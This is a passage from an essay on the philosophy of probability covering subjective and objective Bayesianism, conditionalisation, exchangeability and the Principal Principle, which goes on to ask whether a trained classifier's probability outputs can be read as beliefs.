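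This is harder to accept for radium. Its atoms decayed at the same rate before there were any people, whereas D'Agostini holds that probability has meaning only as long as there are human beings who want to know something. He replies that the physicist's number comes from a model, and that people's confidence in an event depends on how much they trust the model. If a physicist has a credence of 0.9 in a model that gives an event a probability of 0.23, and a credence of 0.1 in another that gives it 0.33, their credence in the event should be 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.24. This is a good account of how physicists should bet, but it does not explain why the model that gives a radium atom a probability of 0.0004 of decaying in a year predicts radium's decay so well. People who believe in objective chance think the explanation lies in the atoms.

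## How personal beliefs learn from evidence

Coherence rules out very little. It permits the cee-lo player's credence of 0.999, and Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person could even be coherently certain that one particular printed sentence rules the universe. He compares coherence with consistency among plain beliefs. We can criticise a consistent set of beliefs if it is false, but a credence of 0.999 is neither true nor false, so subjectivists need some other ground for criticising it.

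The subjectivists who follow de Finetti most closely add only a rule for changing credences when evidence comes in. Others also tie credences to frequencies or objective chances, or restrict the credences a person may start with.

### Conditionalisation

The rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. Somebody who learns E, and nothing stronger, should adopt as their new credence in X their old credence in X given E:

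P_new(X) = P_old(X | E), provided that P_old(E) > 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this learning into two steps. A person first lowers their credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, and then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. With the box of 99 fair dice and one trick die that always lands on six, a person's credences before the three throws are 0.01 in "trick die, three sixes", 0.0046 in "fair die, three sixes" and 0.9854 in "fair die, some other result". When three sixes come up, the last credence falls to zero and the others grow to 0.69 and 0.31. The ratio between these two stays the same because both possibilities include three sixes, so the result does not favour either.

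Bayes' theorem gives the same 0.69, but it only relates credences that a person holds at one time, so it doesn't require anyone to move to 0.69 after seeing the evidence. Someone could have a credence of 0.69 in the trick die given three sixes, see three sixes, and keep their credence in the trick die at 0.01 without breaking any axiom at any moment.

The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller therefore extended the Dutch book argument to changes of credence. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be windy and 0.4 that it will rain given wind, but plans to raise the credence in rain to 0.6 on feeling the wind. Tonight the person sells a bookie, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is wind and rain. They agree to cancel this sale if there is no wind. The person also pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if there is wind. If the wind blows, the person buys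 a $1 ticket on rain from the bookie for 60 cents. The payouts on the two rain tickets cancel out, leaving a loss of 20 cents. The wind ticket pays 20 cents, which covers that loss but not the 10 cents the ticket cost. If there is no wind, the person loses the same 10 cents. The bookie has to know the plan in advance, so the argument applies more clearly to planned departures from the rule than to unplanned ones.

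Evidence is often uncertain. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 1994) describes a birdwatcher who knows that 70% of red birds and 10% of other birds are cardinals. A bird flies past, and the birdwatcher becomes 80% sure that it was red. The sensible credence that it was a cardinal is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. This calculation applies a more general rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Conditionalisation is the special case in which the birdwatcher is certain that the bird was red, so the 0.8 becomes 1.

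### The rule of succession

Conditionalisation lets us learn a success rate from a record of past results. If we know nothing about how often a procedure succeeds, we can start with a uniform prior, which spreads our credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

We can picture it with points on a line of length 1. Drop a marker on the line at random, and let its distance from the left end be the unknown rate. Each trial is another random point, which counts as a success if it lands to the left of the marker. If the marker is at 0.7, 70% of trials succeed, as they should. After n trials there are n + 1 points on the line, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, because all the points landed in the same way and the newest is as likely to be the leftmost as to be the second from the left, and so on. If s of the trials succeeded, then s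 + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the marker. The credence that the next trial succeeds is therefore

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace stated the rule of succession for unbroken runs, where N successes in a row give a credence of (N + 1)/(N + 2) in another. The rule works as if we had seen one success and one failure before the trials, so after 7 successes in 10 trials, the credence in another is 8/12, or 0.667. A stronger prior, equivalent to five earlier successes and five earlier failures, gives 12/20, or 0.6, after the same ten trials.

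| Evidence | Uniform prior | Prior worth 5 successes and 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.6996 | 0.698 |

The probabilities reached from the two priors differ by 0.067 after ten trials and by less than 0.002 after a thousand. People who start with different opinions can end up nearly agreeing if they conditionalise on the same evidence. This is the subjectivists' best answer to the charge that their probabilities are a matter of taste.

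How quickly they agree depends on their priors, and neither coherence nor conditionalisation limits how resistant to evidence a prior may be. Suppose the cee-lo optimist's 0.999 carries as much weight as 999 earlier wins and one loss. After two wins in 400 rounds, it falls to 1,001/1,400, or 0.715, which is still absurdly high. After 200 wins in 40,000 rounds, it falls to 0.029. If the prior had a thousand times as much weight, the first 400 rounds would lower it only to 0.9986.

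One formula also seems unlikely to suit every subject. After a single success, the rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 for a second. That seems too high for an ordinary coin that has landed heads once, and too low for a new chemical that has dissolved in water once. The rule assumes a uniform prior, which leaves out the many things we already know about coins and chemicals.

### Priors of zero

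Evidence cannot change a prior of zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by P(E | H)/P(E), and zero times anything is zero. Someone who gives zero credence to there being a trick die in the box will still give it zero after a hundred sixes in a row, whereas someone who starts with a credence of one in a million will reach 0.91 after nine sixes. The optimist who is certain that the winning rate is 0.999 gives every other rate a probability of zero, and so stays at 0.999 even after conditionalising on 398 losses.

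Many philosophers therefore require regularity, which means giving positive credence to everything possible. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, counts it as a condition of being reasonable, because a person without it would refuse to believe some propositions no matter how strong the evidence. Oddly, though, the requirement allows a credence of 0.999 in the claim that a printed sentence rules the universe, but not a credence of 0.

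Even the uniform prior gives zero credence to the law that all ravens are black, because it spreads credence over infinitely many rates and so gives none to any single rate, including a rate of exactly 1. After 100 black ravens and no others, the credence that the next 100 will all be black is 101/201, or about a half. For the next 10,000 it is 0.01, and for an endless series it is zero. Carnap's formula has the same consequence, which many people dislike because scientists seem able to confirm general laws. A different prior can avoid it. A person who starts with a credence of 0.1 that all ravens are black, and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the rates, will have a credence of 0.92 in the law after 100 black ravens. But the rules of probability don't require anyone to start with that 0.1.

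### Exchangeability

A strict subjectivist should be uneasy about the "unknown rate" in these calculations. If every probability is somebody's degree of belief, the coin itself has no probability that could be unknown. De Finetti (1937) solved this problem in *La prévision* by starting from a judgement about observations alone.

A person judges a series of observations exchangeable if they think the order of the outcomes makes no difference to its probability. For three tosses, they must give heads-tails-tails, tails-heads-tails and tails-tails-heads the same credence. McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023) defines an infinite series as exchangeable when this holds for every finite selection from it. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. Someone who treats the tosses as independent, with a fixed credence of 1/2 in heads each time, will still have that credence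 after a hundred heads in a row, whereas someone who only thinks the order is irrelevant can learn from them.

De Finetti's representation theorem is about a person who judges an endless series of successes and failures to be exchangeable. Their credence in any particular sequence of n results, s of them successes, must have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ).

The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability the sequence would have if the trials were independent and each succeeded with probability θ. The integral averages these probabilities over all rates θ from 0 to 1, weighted by μ.

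D'Agostini's six boxes are a simple case. The shares of white balls in them are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a person draws from one box, putting the ball back each time. Here μ gives each share a weight of 1/6, and the weights describe the person's uncertainty about which box it is. The theorem is remarkable because it doesn't require any boxes. Someone who has never thought about rates, and has judged only that order doesn't matter, has exactly the credences they would have if they were drawing from a box with unknown contents. If μ is uniform over all shares from 0 to 1, three successes in a row have probability 1/4 and each sequence with two successes in three has probability 1/12, the same numbers that Carnap gave to his three balls.

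When results come in, conditionalisation multiplies each rate's weight by the probability that the rate gave to those results, then rescales all the weights. Lecture notes from Imperial College London describe the rate as the frequency that the series would settle at in the limit. A subjectivist can therefore speak of an "unknown frequency" and have credences about it without supposing that the coin has an objective chance. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, recommends the theorem to statisticians partly because it makes the connection between the subjective and frequency interpretations easier to understand.

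Coherence alone allows someone to see 100 black ravens and become less confident that the next will be black, but the theorem rules this out for an infinite exchangeable series. In such a series, the credence in two successes is the average of θ², which is never less than the square of the average of θ, so a first success can't lower the credence in a second. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *DeFinetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, explain that the classical theorem fails for some finite series for the same reason. If we draw without replacement from an urn of five black and five white balls, the order makes no difference, but drawing a black ball lowers the credence that the next will be black from 1/2 to 4/9, which no mixture of rates can do.

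But exchangeability is an opinion, and a person is free not to hold it. Schwarz doubts that rational credences should be symmetrical in this way. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 100 tosses. Most people would expect heads next. A person who judged the tosses exchangeable and started with a uniform prior can use only the totals, 50 heads and 50 tails, so their credence in heads will be 1/2. To avoid this mistake, we have to give some credence to patterns from the start.

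In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives an example that exchangeability has to explain. The probability that an atom of a certain uranium isotope will disintegrate in a year looks as objective as its mass, and physicists calculate it from quantities in textbooks. Ramsey was willing to accept two concepts of probability, one for cases like this and another for belief. De Finetti accepted only belief, and argued that physicists agree because they share judgements of exchangeability and a great deal of data. This explains their agreement, but not why uranium atoms are a good subject for such judgements and alternating coins are a bad one. Somebody who believes in objective chance can easily explain why uranium atoms are a good subject, because on that view every atom of the isotope has the same chance of decaying.

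### Chance as a guide to belief

Lewis called himself a subjectivist but thought that science needs both credence and objective chance, which he took to apply to single events. He proposed a rule to connect them, the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences of someone who has not yet learned anything. M-Phi's *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), a post on a philosophy blog, uses Lewis's name for such a person, a "superbaby". Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any admissible evidence that is compatible with X. Then

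C(A | XE) = x.

Lewis offers no proof of the principle. He asks his readers some questions about a coin toss due at noon and hopes they find his answers obvious. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. It should still be 50% if the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as you remain sure of the chance. The record matters only because it might change your mind about the chance. If your credence is 27% that the chance is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, then your credence in heads should be the weighted average, which is 62%.

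The word "admissible" excludes a different kind of evidence. Suppose it is now afternoon, and a reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You are as sure as ever that the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should be close to 100%. Meacham's *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows the toss in advance. Without the restriction, the principle would contradict the rules of probability. Schwarz's *Can evidence be inadmissible?* notes that if E includes the information that A is false, then C(A | XE) has to be 0 whatever the chance was.

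Lewis did not define admissible evidence, but he suggested that information about the past is usually admissible, as is information about how chances depend on the past. Suppose you enter a labyrinth at 11:00, choosing your turns by tossing a coin, with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. A map is admissible at 11:00, but the news that your chance will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 is not, because you would learn from it that you will make some bad turns.

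Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant because the original conflicts with a view that attracted him, that chances are summaries of everything that ever happens. On that view, a theory that gives a coin an even chance on every toss also gives a small chance to a future of nothing but heads, which would make the theory false. The principle then requires a positive credence in a future that the theory rules out.

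Under the Principal Principle, a cee-lo optimist who accepts that the die is fair, and has no information from the future, must have a credence of 1/216 in a win, so 0.999 is unreasonable. The principle doesn't require this of a player who is convinced that the die is loaded. Strict followers of de Finetti can ignore the principle, since they don't believe that chances exist.

### Toadstools and experts

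Ramsey had suggested a standard that uses frequencies instead of chances. He considered a person who, on seeing a yellow toadstool, always forms an opinion about whether it is unwholesome, and asked what degree of belief would be best for a person with this habit. He answered that it is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If the proportion is 70%, the best credence is 0.7. The squared penalty from the previous section gives the same answer, since a person who always states the same number gets the lowest average penalty by stating 0.7. Ramsey's standard is a form of calibration, and it applies to people whether or not they know the proportion.

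This answers much of the opening objection, because facts about the world now determine which credence is best. But the reference class problem returns. The person could have formed separate habits for yellow toadstools with and without a ring on the stem, and the best credence for the same toadstool might then be different. Ramsey's standard gives the best credence for a given habit, but we still need a reason to prefer one habit to another.

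People also adopt credences from those who know more. If you regard a weather forecaster as an expert and learn that she gives rain a probability of 0.1, your credence in rain should be 0.1. Lewis's principle treats chance as this kind of expert. Hájek thinks all such rules need exceptions, because anyone who already knows whether it rained should ignore the forecast. Experts don't have to be more coherent than other people. De Finetti used to ask his students, and the porter, to name betting prices for Italian football matches. Gillies reports that the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else, nearly always did best.

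### Objective Bayesians

Objective Bayesians think that evidence largely or wholly determines what a person's credences should be. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, but adding restrictions on priors moves their view gradually toward the objective one. The most restrictive view is the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that any body of evidence permits exactly one set of credences. On this view, two detectives with the same clues could not reasonably differ about how likely a suspect is to be guilty.

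The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a more moderate version. He requires credences to be coherent and to match the evidence about frequencies and chances, and otherwise to be as even as possible, usually by maximising entropy. This would exclude the optimist, whose evidence is a symmetrical die and two wins in 400 rounds. Bacchus and colleagues describe a mechanical way of deriving credences from information. They list every possible world of a given size, treat them all as equally likely, and conditionalise on what is known. The credence in a claim is then the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true.

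These rules have the same problem as the principle of indifference. Spreading credence evenly over the rate of success gives 0.667 after 7 successes in 10. Spreading it evenly over the square of the rate gives 9/13, or 0.692, and nothing in the evidence favours the rate over its square. After 700 successes in 1,000 the two differ by only 0.0003, so the choice matters little when there is plenty of data. Treating all worlds as equally likely is worse. In Carnap's example, it left the credence that the third ball was black at 1/2 even after the first ball turned out to be black. It works when we already know proportions, such as how many red birds are cardinals, but it can't learn them from a list of individual birds. Accepting the Principal Principle also doesn't commit anyone to the principle of indifference, as M-Phi argues.

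Jaynes wanted any two people with the same prior information to assign the same probabilities, beginning from complete ignorance. D'Agostini finds this naive and asks when this state of ignorance is supposed to occur, "At conception or at birth?" He argues that no two people ever have the same information, and that "subjective" doesn't mean "arbitrary", because a responsible person takes everything they know into account, including the fact that others would offer different odds. This describes responsible people fairly, but the objection was about irresponsible people, whose probabilities can still be coherent.

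The objection is now much weaker for events that repeat. An optimist who gives some credence to every winning rate and thinks the order of the rounds is irrelevant will eventually reach the truth, although it may take a million rounds. The sentence that rules the universe is a harder case because no series of trials bears on it and it has no chance that could guide anyone. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because applying it to "it does" and "it doesn't" gives 1/2, and we need to be able to say that the idea was wildly implausible to begin with. The philosopher Timothy Williamson allows for such judgments by assuming a starting distribution that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. He declines to define that plausibility, and nobody has found a general rule for calculating it.

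## The argument for reading a learning system's output as its belief

A learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many of these systems output probabilities, which nobody chose the way a forecaster chooses to say 40%. Asai holds in a memo that a distribution returned by such a system is a belief the system has. Whether that is right depends partly on where the distribution comes from.

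### How a classifier gets its probabilities

A classifier is a learning system that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose a hospital wants one that uses a patient's pre-operation form to predict full recovery, partial recovery or no recovery. The program combines the entries on the form with its parameters and calculates a score for each category, say 2, 1 and 0. The scores can be any numbers, so a last step converts them into a probability distribution. The usual method is to raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. Here the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

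This step produces positive numbers that sum to 1 whatever the scores are, so even a program with random parameters that has never processed a patient's form outputs a distribution. The fact that the numbers for one form satisfy the axioms is therefore no evidence that they are beliefs, just as the slices of a cake satisfy the axioms without being probabilities.

Training changes the parameters. The procedure runs the program on the forms of past patients, whose results the hospital knows, and calculates a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the program gave to what occurred. For the patient above, the loss is 0.41 (using natural logarithms) after a full recovery and 2.41 after no recovery at all. The procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times.

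To see where this leads, take only two outcomes, recovery and no recovery, and 100 patients whose forms are identical. Seventy of them recovered. The program has to give all 100 the same probability of recovery, p, because nothing on the forms distinguishes them. The average log loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

As p rises, the first term falls at a rate of 0.7/p and the second rises at a rate of 0.3/(1 − p). The two rates are equal at p = 0.7, where the loss is lowest.

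If we instead rewarded the program with the plain probability it gave to the truth, its average reward would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises until p = 1.

| Probability of recovery | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average probability given to the truth (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
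| 1 | infinite | 0.700 |

The log loss is infinite at p = 1 because the program would have given a probability of zero to 30 results that occurred.

### Proper scoring rules

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the squared penalty that made it best for de Finetti's miser to state his real credence. The exact definition is short. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution P when y occurs, and let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when the outcomes have the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

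S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest weather forecaster could not "play", and chose the squared penalty.

The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear score, which is the probability given to the true outcome, is improper despite its intuitive appeal. It encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely. For yes-or-no events, the linear score is equivalent to the miser's unsquared penalty. Gneiting and Raftery also report a theorem by José Bernardo that explains why logarithms are so common in this field. If we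 score a forecast of a continuous quantity only by the density it gave to the value that occurred, then under mild conditions the logarithm is the only proper rule, apart from multiplying by a constant or adding a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

The inequality has two uses because Q can stand for two things. If Q is what a forecaster believes, the forecaster expects the lowest penalty from reporting that belief, so economists use proper rules to find out what people think. If Q is the distribution of the data, the model that matches it has the lowest average penalty, so statisticians use the same rules to fit models. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the classifier's 0.7 is a belief or a share of past patients.

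A forecaster has a credence before anybody offers a penalty, and the penalty only gives them a reason to reveal it. The classifier, however, starts with random parameters, and the penalty produces the 0.7. Training with a proper scoring rule is therefore no evidence that the classifier already had an opinion and is now reporting it honestly.

### Asai's agents

Asai defines machine learning as finding the distribution that maximises the average probability of the data, which is the linear score. Asai then switches to log loss, arguing that the best choice stays the same because the logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does. The best choice does stay the same for a single observation, but not for an average, as the table shows. With 100 identical forms, the definition as written would give recovery a probability of 1.

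The memo's central theorem is that, if nothing limits which distributions a system can represent, the best one is an exact copy of the dataset's distribution. The proof uses log loss. The average log loss is the entropy of the dataset's distribution plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the system's distribution matches the dataset's. In the hospital example the entropy is 0.611. A program that outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is the divergence. The theorem is correct, and putting the logarithm into the definition would repair the memo.

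Asai's proposal about belief is also a definition, in which an agent is any function that takes a variable and returns a probability distribution over its values. The memo describes four kinds of agent, which can each assign a different distribution to the same variable. For example, the variable might be whether patients with a certain form recover. The "ground truth", which Asai compares to the view of God in some monotheistic religions, might give recovery a probability of 0.66. The dataset gives it 0.70, because 70 of 100 patients recovered. A doctor who labels the form "will recover" gives it 1. The trained classifier gives it 0.69, because its parameters must also fit many other forms.

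Assigning each distribution to an agent is useful because statisticians often write p for all four, and saying whose distribution we mean removes much of the confusion. But doing so doesn't establish that the classifier believes anything, because a dataset is also an agent by this definition, and nobody thinks a file of 100 records is 70% confident of something. The dataset's distribution is a frequency, so a distribution can belong to one of Asai's agents and still be a frequency.

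### Two senses of "belief"

In the modelling sense, a system's belief is a distribution that we assign to the system as its own, without claiming that it has a mind. Asai's definition requires only this sense of belief. Kim and Kang (2026) use "subjective probability" in the same sense in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, explaining that "subjective" means only that the number is the machine's output and may differ from the true probability, if there is one.

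In the mental-state sense, a system's belief is an inner state that plays the same role as graded confidence does in a person. A person's confidence changes with evidence, combines with their other opinions and wants, and affects what they do and say. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (Kim 2024), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, takes a position between the two senses. It calls a machine's probability a belief analogue, because nobody has shown that machines have minds, and defends the analogy on the grounds that computational models of machine intelligence are based on an understanding of human intelligence. This is weak support, since pocket calculators are also based on an understanding of human arithmetic.

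A definition can't show that a classifier's output is a belief in either sense and not an objective frequency. The general argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. The output concerns a single case.
2. The output changes with the data, the design and the random starting point of training, while the world stays the same.
3. For an input that is not in the data, the output is not a count of anything.
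4. The output can concern a settled fact, whose objective chance is 0 or 1.
5. The output can guide decisions as a credence does.

Four of these are reasons to reject an objective reading. Only the claim about decisions is a positive reason to speak of belief.

### One patient or everyone with the same form

The hospital runs the classifier to learn about the patient who is waiting, but frequencies describe groups, which is why von Mises refused to speak of one man's probability of death. If the classifier's output of 0.69 is about this patient's operation, it seems it must be a degree of belief.

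However, the program processes only the entries on a form. Everyone with the same entries gets 0.69, so the number may describe that group rather than the individual patient. If the hospital adds a question about blood pressure, the same patient may get a different number, which is the reference class problem again.

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid concludes that reasoning from groups to individuals can't be made entirely satisfactory. He instead takes individual risks as basic and works out what they imply for the frequencies in groups. This leads to essentially one correct risk for each person, relative to a specified body of information, though typically nobody can compute it. If he is right, a number for a single case can be correct or incorrect without being anybody's degree of belief, as long as we specify the information it is relative to.

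Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from records of women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to treat it as her own risk, as long as everyone understands that the figure depends on a model and that different categories would have given a different number.

The single-case premise supports belief in the modelling sense, because the number depends on which information the program uses. It doesn't support belief in the mental-state sense. The doctors could have looked up 87% in a printed table, which isn't confident of anything even though it gives a number for one patient.

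### Different programs for the same patient

Training usually starts from random parameters, so a hospital that trains the same design twice on the same data may get 0.66 from one program and 0.71 from the other for the same patient. Changing the design or adding another year of records could also change the output. None of this affects the patient, so the output can't be a property of the patient.

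Höltgen points out that two programs can give different probabilities even when they use the same information and the same data and have the same average loss. Suppose that 100 patients had form X, 100 had form Y, and 70 in each group recovered. One program gives a probability of recovery of 0.8 for X and 0.6 for Y, and another gives 0.6 for X and 0.8 for Y. Both have an average log loss of 0.636, but their predictions differ by 0.2 for every patient.

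This premise shows only that the output is not identical to an objective probability. The output may still be an estimate of one, because estimates of any objective quantity vary in the same way. Astronomers using different telescopes and methods get different figures for the mass of Saturn, and nobody concludes that its mass is a matter of belief. Different samples from one urn also give different estimates of the share of black balls.

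A defender of the belief reading can reply that astronomers can check their figure for Saturn's mass by other methods, and that the results converge as measurements improve. Nobody can check one patient's probability of recovery this way, because the patient either recovers or doesn't. Kim and Kang make the same point about forecasts in general, noting that an outcome is compatible with more than one value of the true probability. But a quantity can exist even if nobody can check it in a single case, and programs usually disagree less when they have plenty of data about similar patients.

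Disagreement between programs is also compatible with the belief reading, since subjectivists expect people with different evidence or priors to disagree. The random starting point is a little like an arbitrary prior, although training adjusts parameters to reduce a penalty and does not apply Bayes' theorem. The disagreement therefore supports the modelling sense, because we have to specify whose distribution we mean. It is not evidence of a mental state, since two badly made thermometers also give different readings in the same room.

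### A form that nobody has handed in before

For the form that 100 patients handed in, a sufficiently flexible classifier would output 0.7, repeating the frequency in the records. Asai's theorem generalises this. If there is no limit on what the program can represent, a perfect fit just copies the data and gives no useful information about an input that the data leave out.

Designers therefore limit the possible functions, so that a program treats some inputs as related. Asai's example is a network for images that responds the same way when the picture moves sideways. The program then applies what it learned from one position to all the others. The number it gives for a new input depends on such limits as well as on the data.

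Suppose the hospital has plenty of records for three groups of patients and none for the fourth. One program assumes that age and smoking each lower the probability of recovery by a fixed amount. Another assumes that each multiplies the odds of recovery by a fixed factor, where the odds are the probability of recovery divided by the probability of no recovery.

| Patients | Share who recovered | Program that subtracts from the probability | Program that multiplies the odds |
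|---|---|---|---|
| Younger non-smokers | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Younger smokers | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Older non-smokers | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Older smokers | no records | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Smoking lowers the probability for younger patients by 0.1, so the first program subtracts 0.1 from 0.7 for older patients and gets 0.60. The second program works with odds, which smoking reduces from 9 to 4 for younger patients. It multiplies the older non-smokers' odds of 7/3 by the same factor, 4/9, and gets odds of about 1.04, or a probability of 0.51. Both programs fit every record perfectly and so have the same log loss. The records include no older smokers, so neither 0.60 nor 0.51 comes from counting them. The choice between the two scales resembles the choice between length and area in the cube factory, and the records don't determine it.

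In practice, many inputs are new. Höltgen observes that when a weather model uses fine enough measurements, its inputs and forecasts may never repeat. If such forecasts were only frequencies of repeated trials, we could replace the models with tables of past cases.

But a number that isn't a count may still be an objective estimate. An engineer who has tested a beam under three loads can calculate how far it will bend under an untested fourth, and the result is an estimate about the beam. In the same way, 0.51 may estimate what fraction of older smokers would recover if the hospital operated on a thousand of them, which we could then check by counting.

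The belief could also be the designer's rather than the system's. A designer supplied the assumption that smoking multiplies the odds, so we could say that 0.51 expresses the designer's opinion and that the program only did the arithmetic. That is plausible for two factors, but much less plausible for a network with millions of parameters, whose designers have no opinion about how its parameters combine and often can't predict its output.

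Of the four reasons against an objective reading, this one most supports reading the output as belief in the modelling sense. The program's output for older smokers depends on the data and on a particular way of going beyond them, and this combination belongs to the program. People's beliefs also go beyond their evidence, so the output shares this feature with beliefs. But anyone can work out 0.51 on paper in two lines, and that calculation also goes beyond the data, although the paper has no mental state.

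### Facts that are already settled

If we give the classifier the form of a patient who had the operation last year, it will still output 0.69. That patient has either recovered or not, so the objective chance of recovery is now 1 or 0. Most image classifiers work only on cases like this, since a photograph already shows a cat or doesn't. An output between 0 and 1 therefore isn't the present chance of the event.

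*It's all in your head* (2026) argues that probabilities always represent a rational degree of belief, whatever the source of the uncertainty. It considers a person predicting the output of a computer program. The output may vary randomly from run to run, or it may be fixed but unknown to the person. In both cases, the person can express the uncertainty with the same kind of number.

This excludes objective chance, but belief isn't the only remaining option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, due to Timothy Williamson, on which probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. A proposed law of nature may be improbable on the present evidence even if its objective chance of being true is 1, or if everybody is irrationally certain of it. This kind of probability is therefore neither a chance nor anybody's actual degree of belief. The classifier's 0.69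 could be an estimate of it, with the form and the hospital's records as the evidence.

Frequencies also apply to the past. Von Mises's figure of 0.011, for example, was the share of insured men who had died in their forty-first year. Höltgen accordingly allows predictions about the past, as long as the predictor has no access to the result.

The premise does show that the output depends on missing information, as the probabilities for Laplace's urns did. This supports the modelling sense of belief, in which 0.69 is the program's distribution given the form, but not the mental-state sense, because information can be missing from a calculation without anybody being uncertain.

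### Acting on the output

People use these outputs in the way that decision theory uses credences. Höltgen gives the example of a person who decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. The person loses 1 unit of utility by carrying it on a dry day, 3 by being caught in the rain without it, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is the better choice whenever p is above 0.25. The formula works the same way whether p is the person's own credence or the output of a weather program.

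How much of a distribution someone needs to make a decision depends on their attitude to risk. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows that a person who wants the best average result needs the whole distribution over the possible states, so credences guide their decision. A risk-averse person can do equally well with a list of outcomes to take seriously, by choosing the action whose worst result on the list is least bad, and so could manage without credences.

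The obvious objection is that a classifier has no betting prices or preferences from which de Finetti or Ramsey could have worked out its credences. It resembles the imaginary monk who has beliefs but no desires, except that we have independent reasons to think a monk has beliefs.

Kim and Kang reply that a machine doesn't need to bet. Ramsey and Savage needed bets because a person's degree of belief is an inner state, which we can't observe directly and the person may want to hide. A machine outputs what it computes. This is a good answer if we are asking which distribution to assign to the machine, although it is harder to apply to language models, which produce several kinds of number for the same question. But the reply defends only the modelling sense, because it identifies the machine's probability with its output and so gives up the idea of an inner state that the output might reveal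 or misrepresent.

Another reply treats the output as an action. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) starts from someone who must act with imperfect knowledge, and counts giving a probability distribution as one of the possible actions. On this approach a classifier acts each time it outputs 0.69, and log loss is the penalty for that action. But the training procedure applies the penalty and changes the parameters to reduce it. Unlike de Finetti's miser, the trained classifier doesn't compare 0.69 with 0.8 and choose the one with the lower penalty.

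According to David Lewis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's credences are the probabilities that, together with a set of utilities, make the best sense of how the person is disposed to behave. This definition could in principle apply to a machine. Suppose we connect the weather program to a motor that hands its owner an umbrella whenever p is above 0.25. The device now behaves as if it had a credence in rain and preferred to keep its owner dry. Höltgen considers a simple machine of this kind, which takes measurements and makes decisions based on probabilities, and finds it implausible that it has degrees of belief.

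The umbrella device gives some reason to agree with him. The losses of 1 and 3 reflect the owner's preferences, and a different owner could set the threshold at 0.6 without changing the weather program. The program outputs a number, and the device uses the owner's preferences to turn it into a decision. In a person, confidence and preferences belong to the same mind and affect each other, as they do in the gambler who can't sleep because of a bet on sleeping well.

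The hospital's classifier is even further from having this kind of confidence, because its parameters usually stay fixed after training. If the next thousand patients with the same form all fail to recover, it will still give the following patient with that form 0.69 unless someone retrains it.

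## Whether the output is an objective frequency after all

If the hospital's classifier kept giving 0.69 through a thousand failures in a row, most people would say the number was wrong. That criticism is easy to make if 0.69 ought to match a frequency, but hard to make if it is a belief in the modelling sense, because the classifier still returns that distribution. Several frequencies might be the one to match, and some are easier to defend than others.

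### A frequency in the process that produces the data

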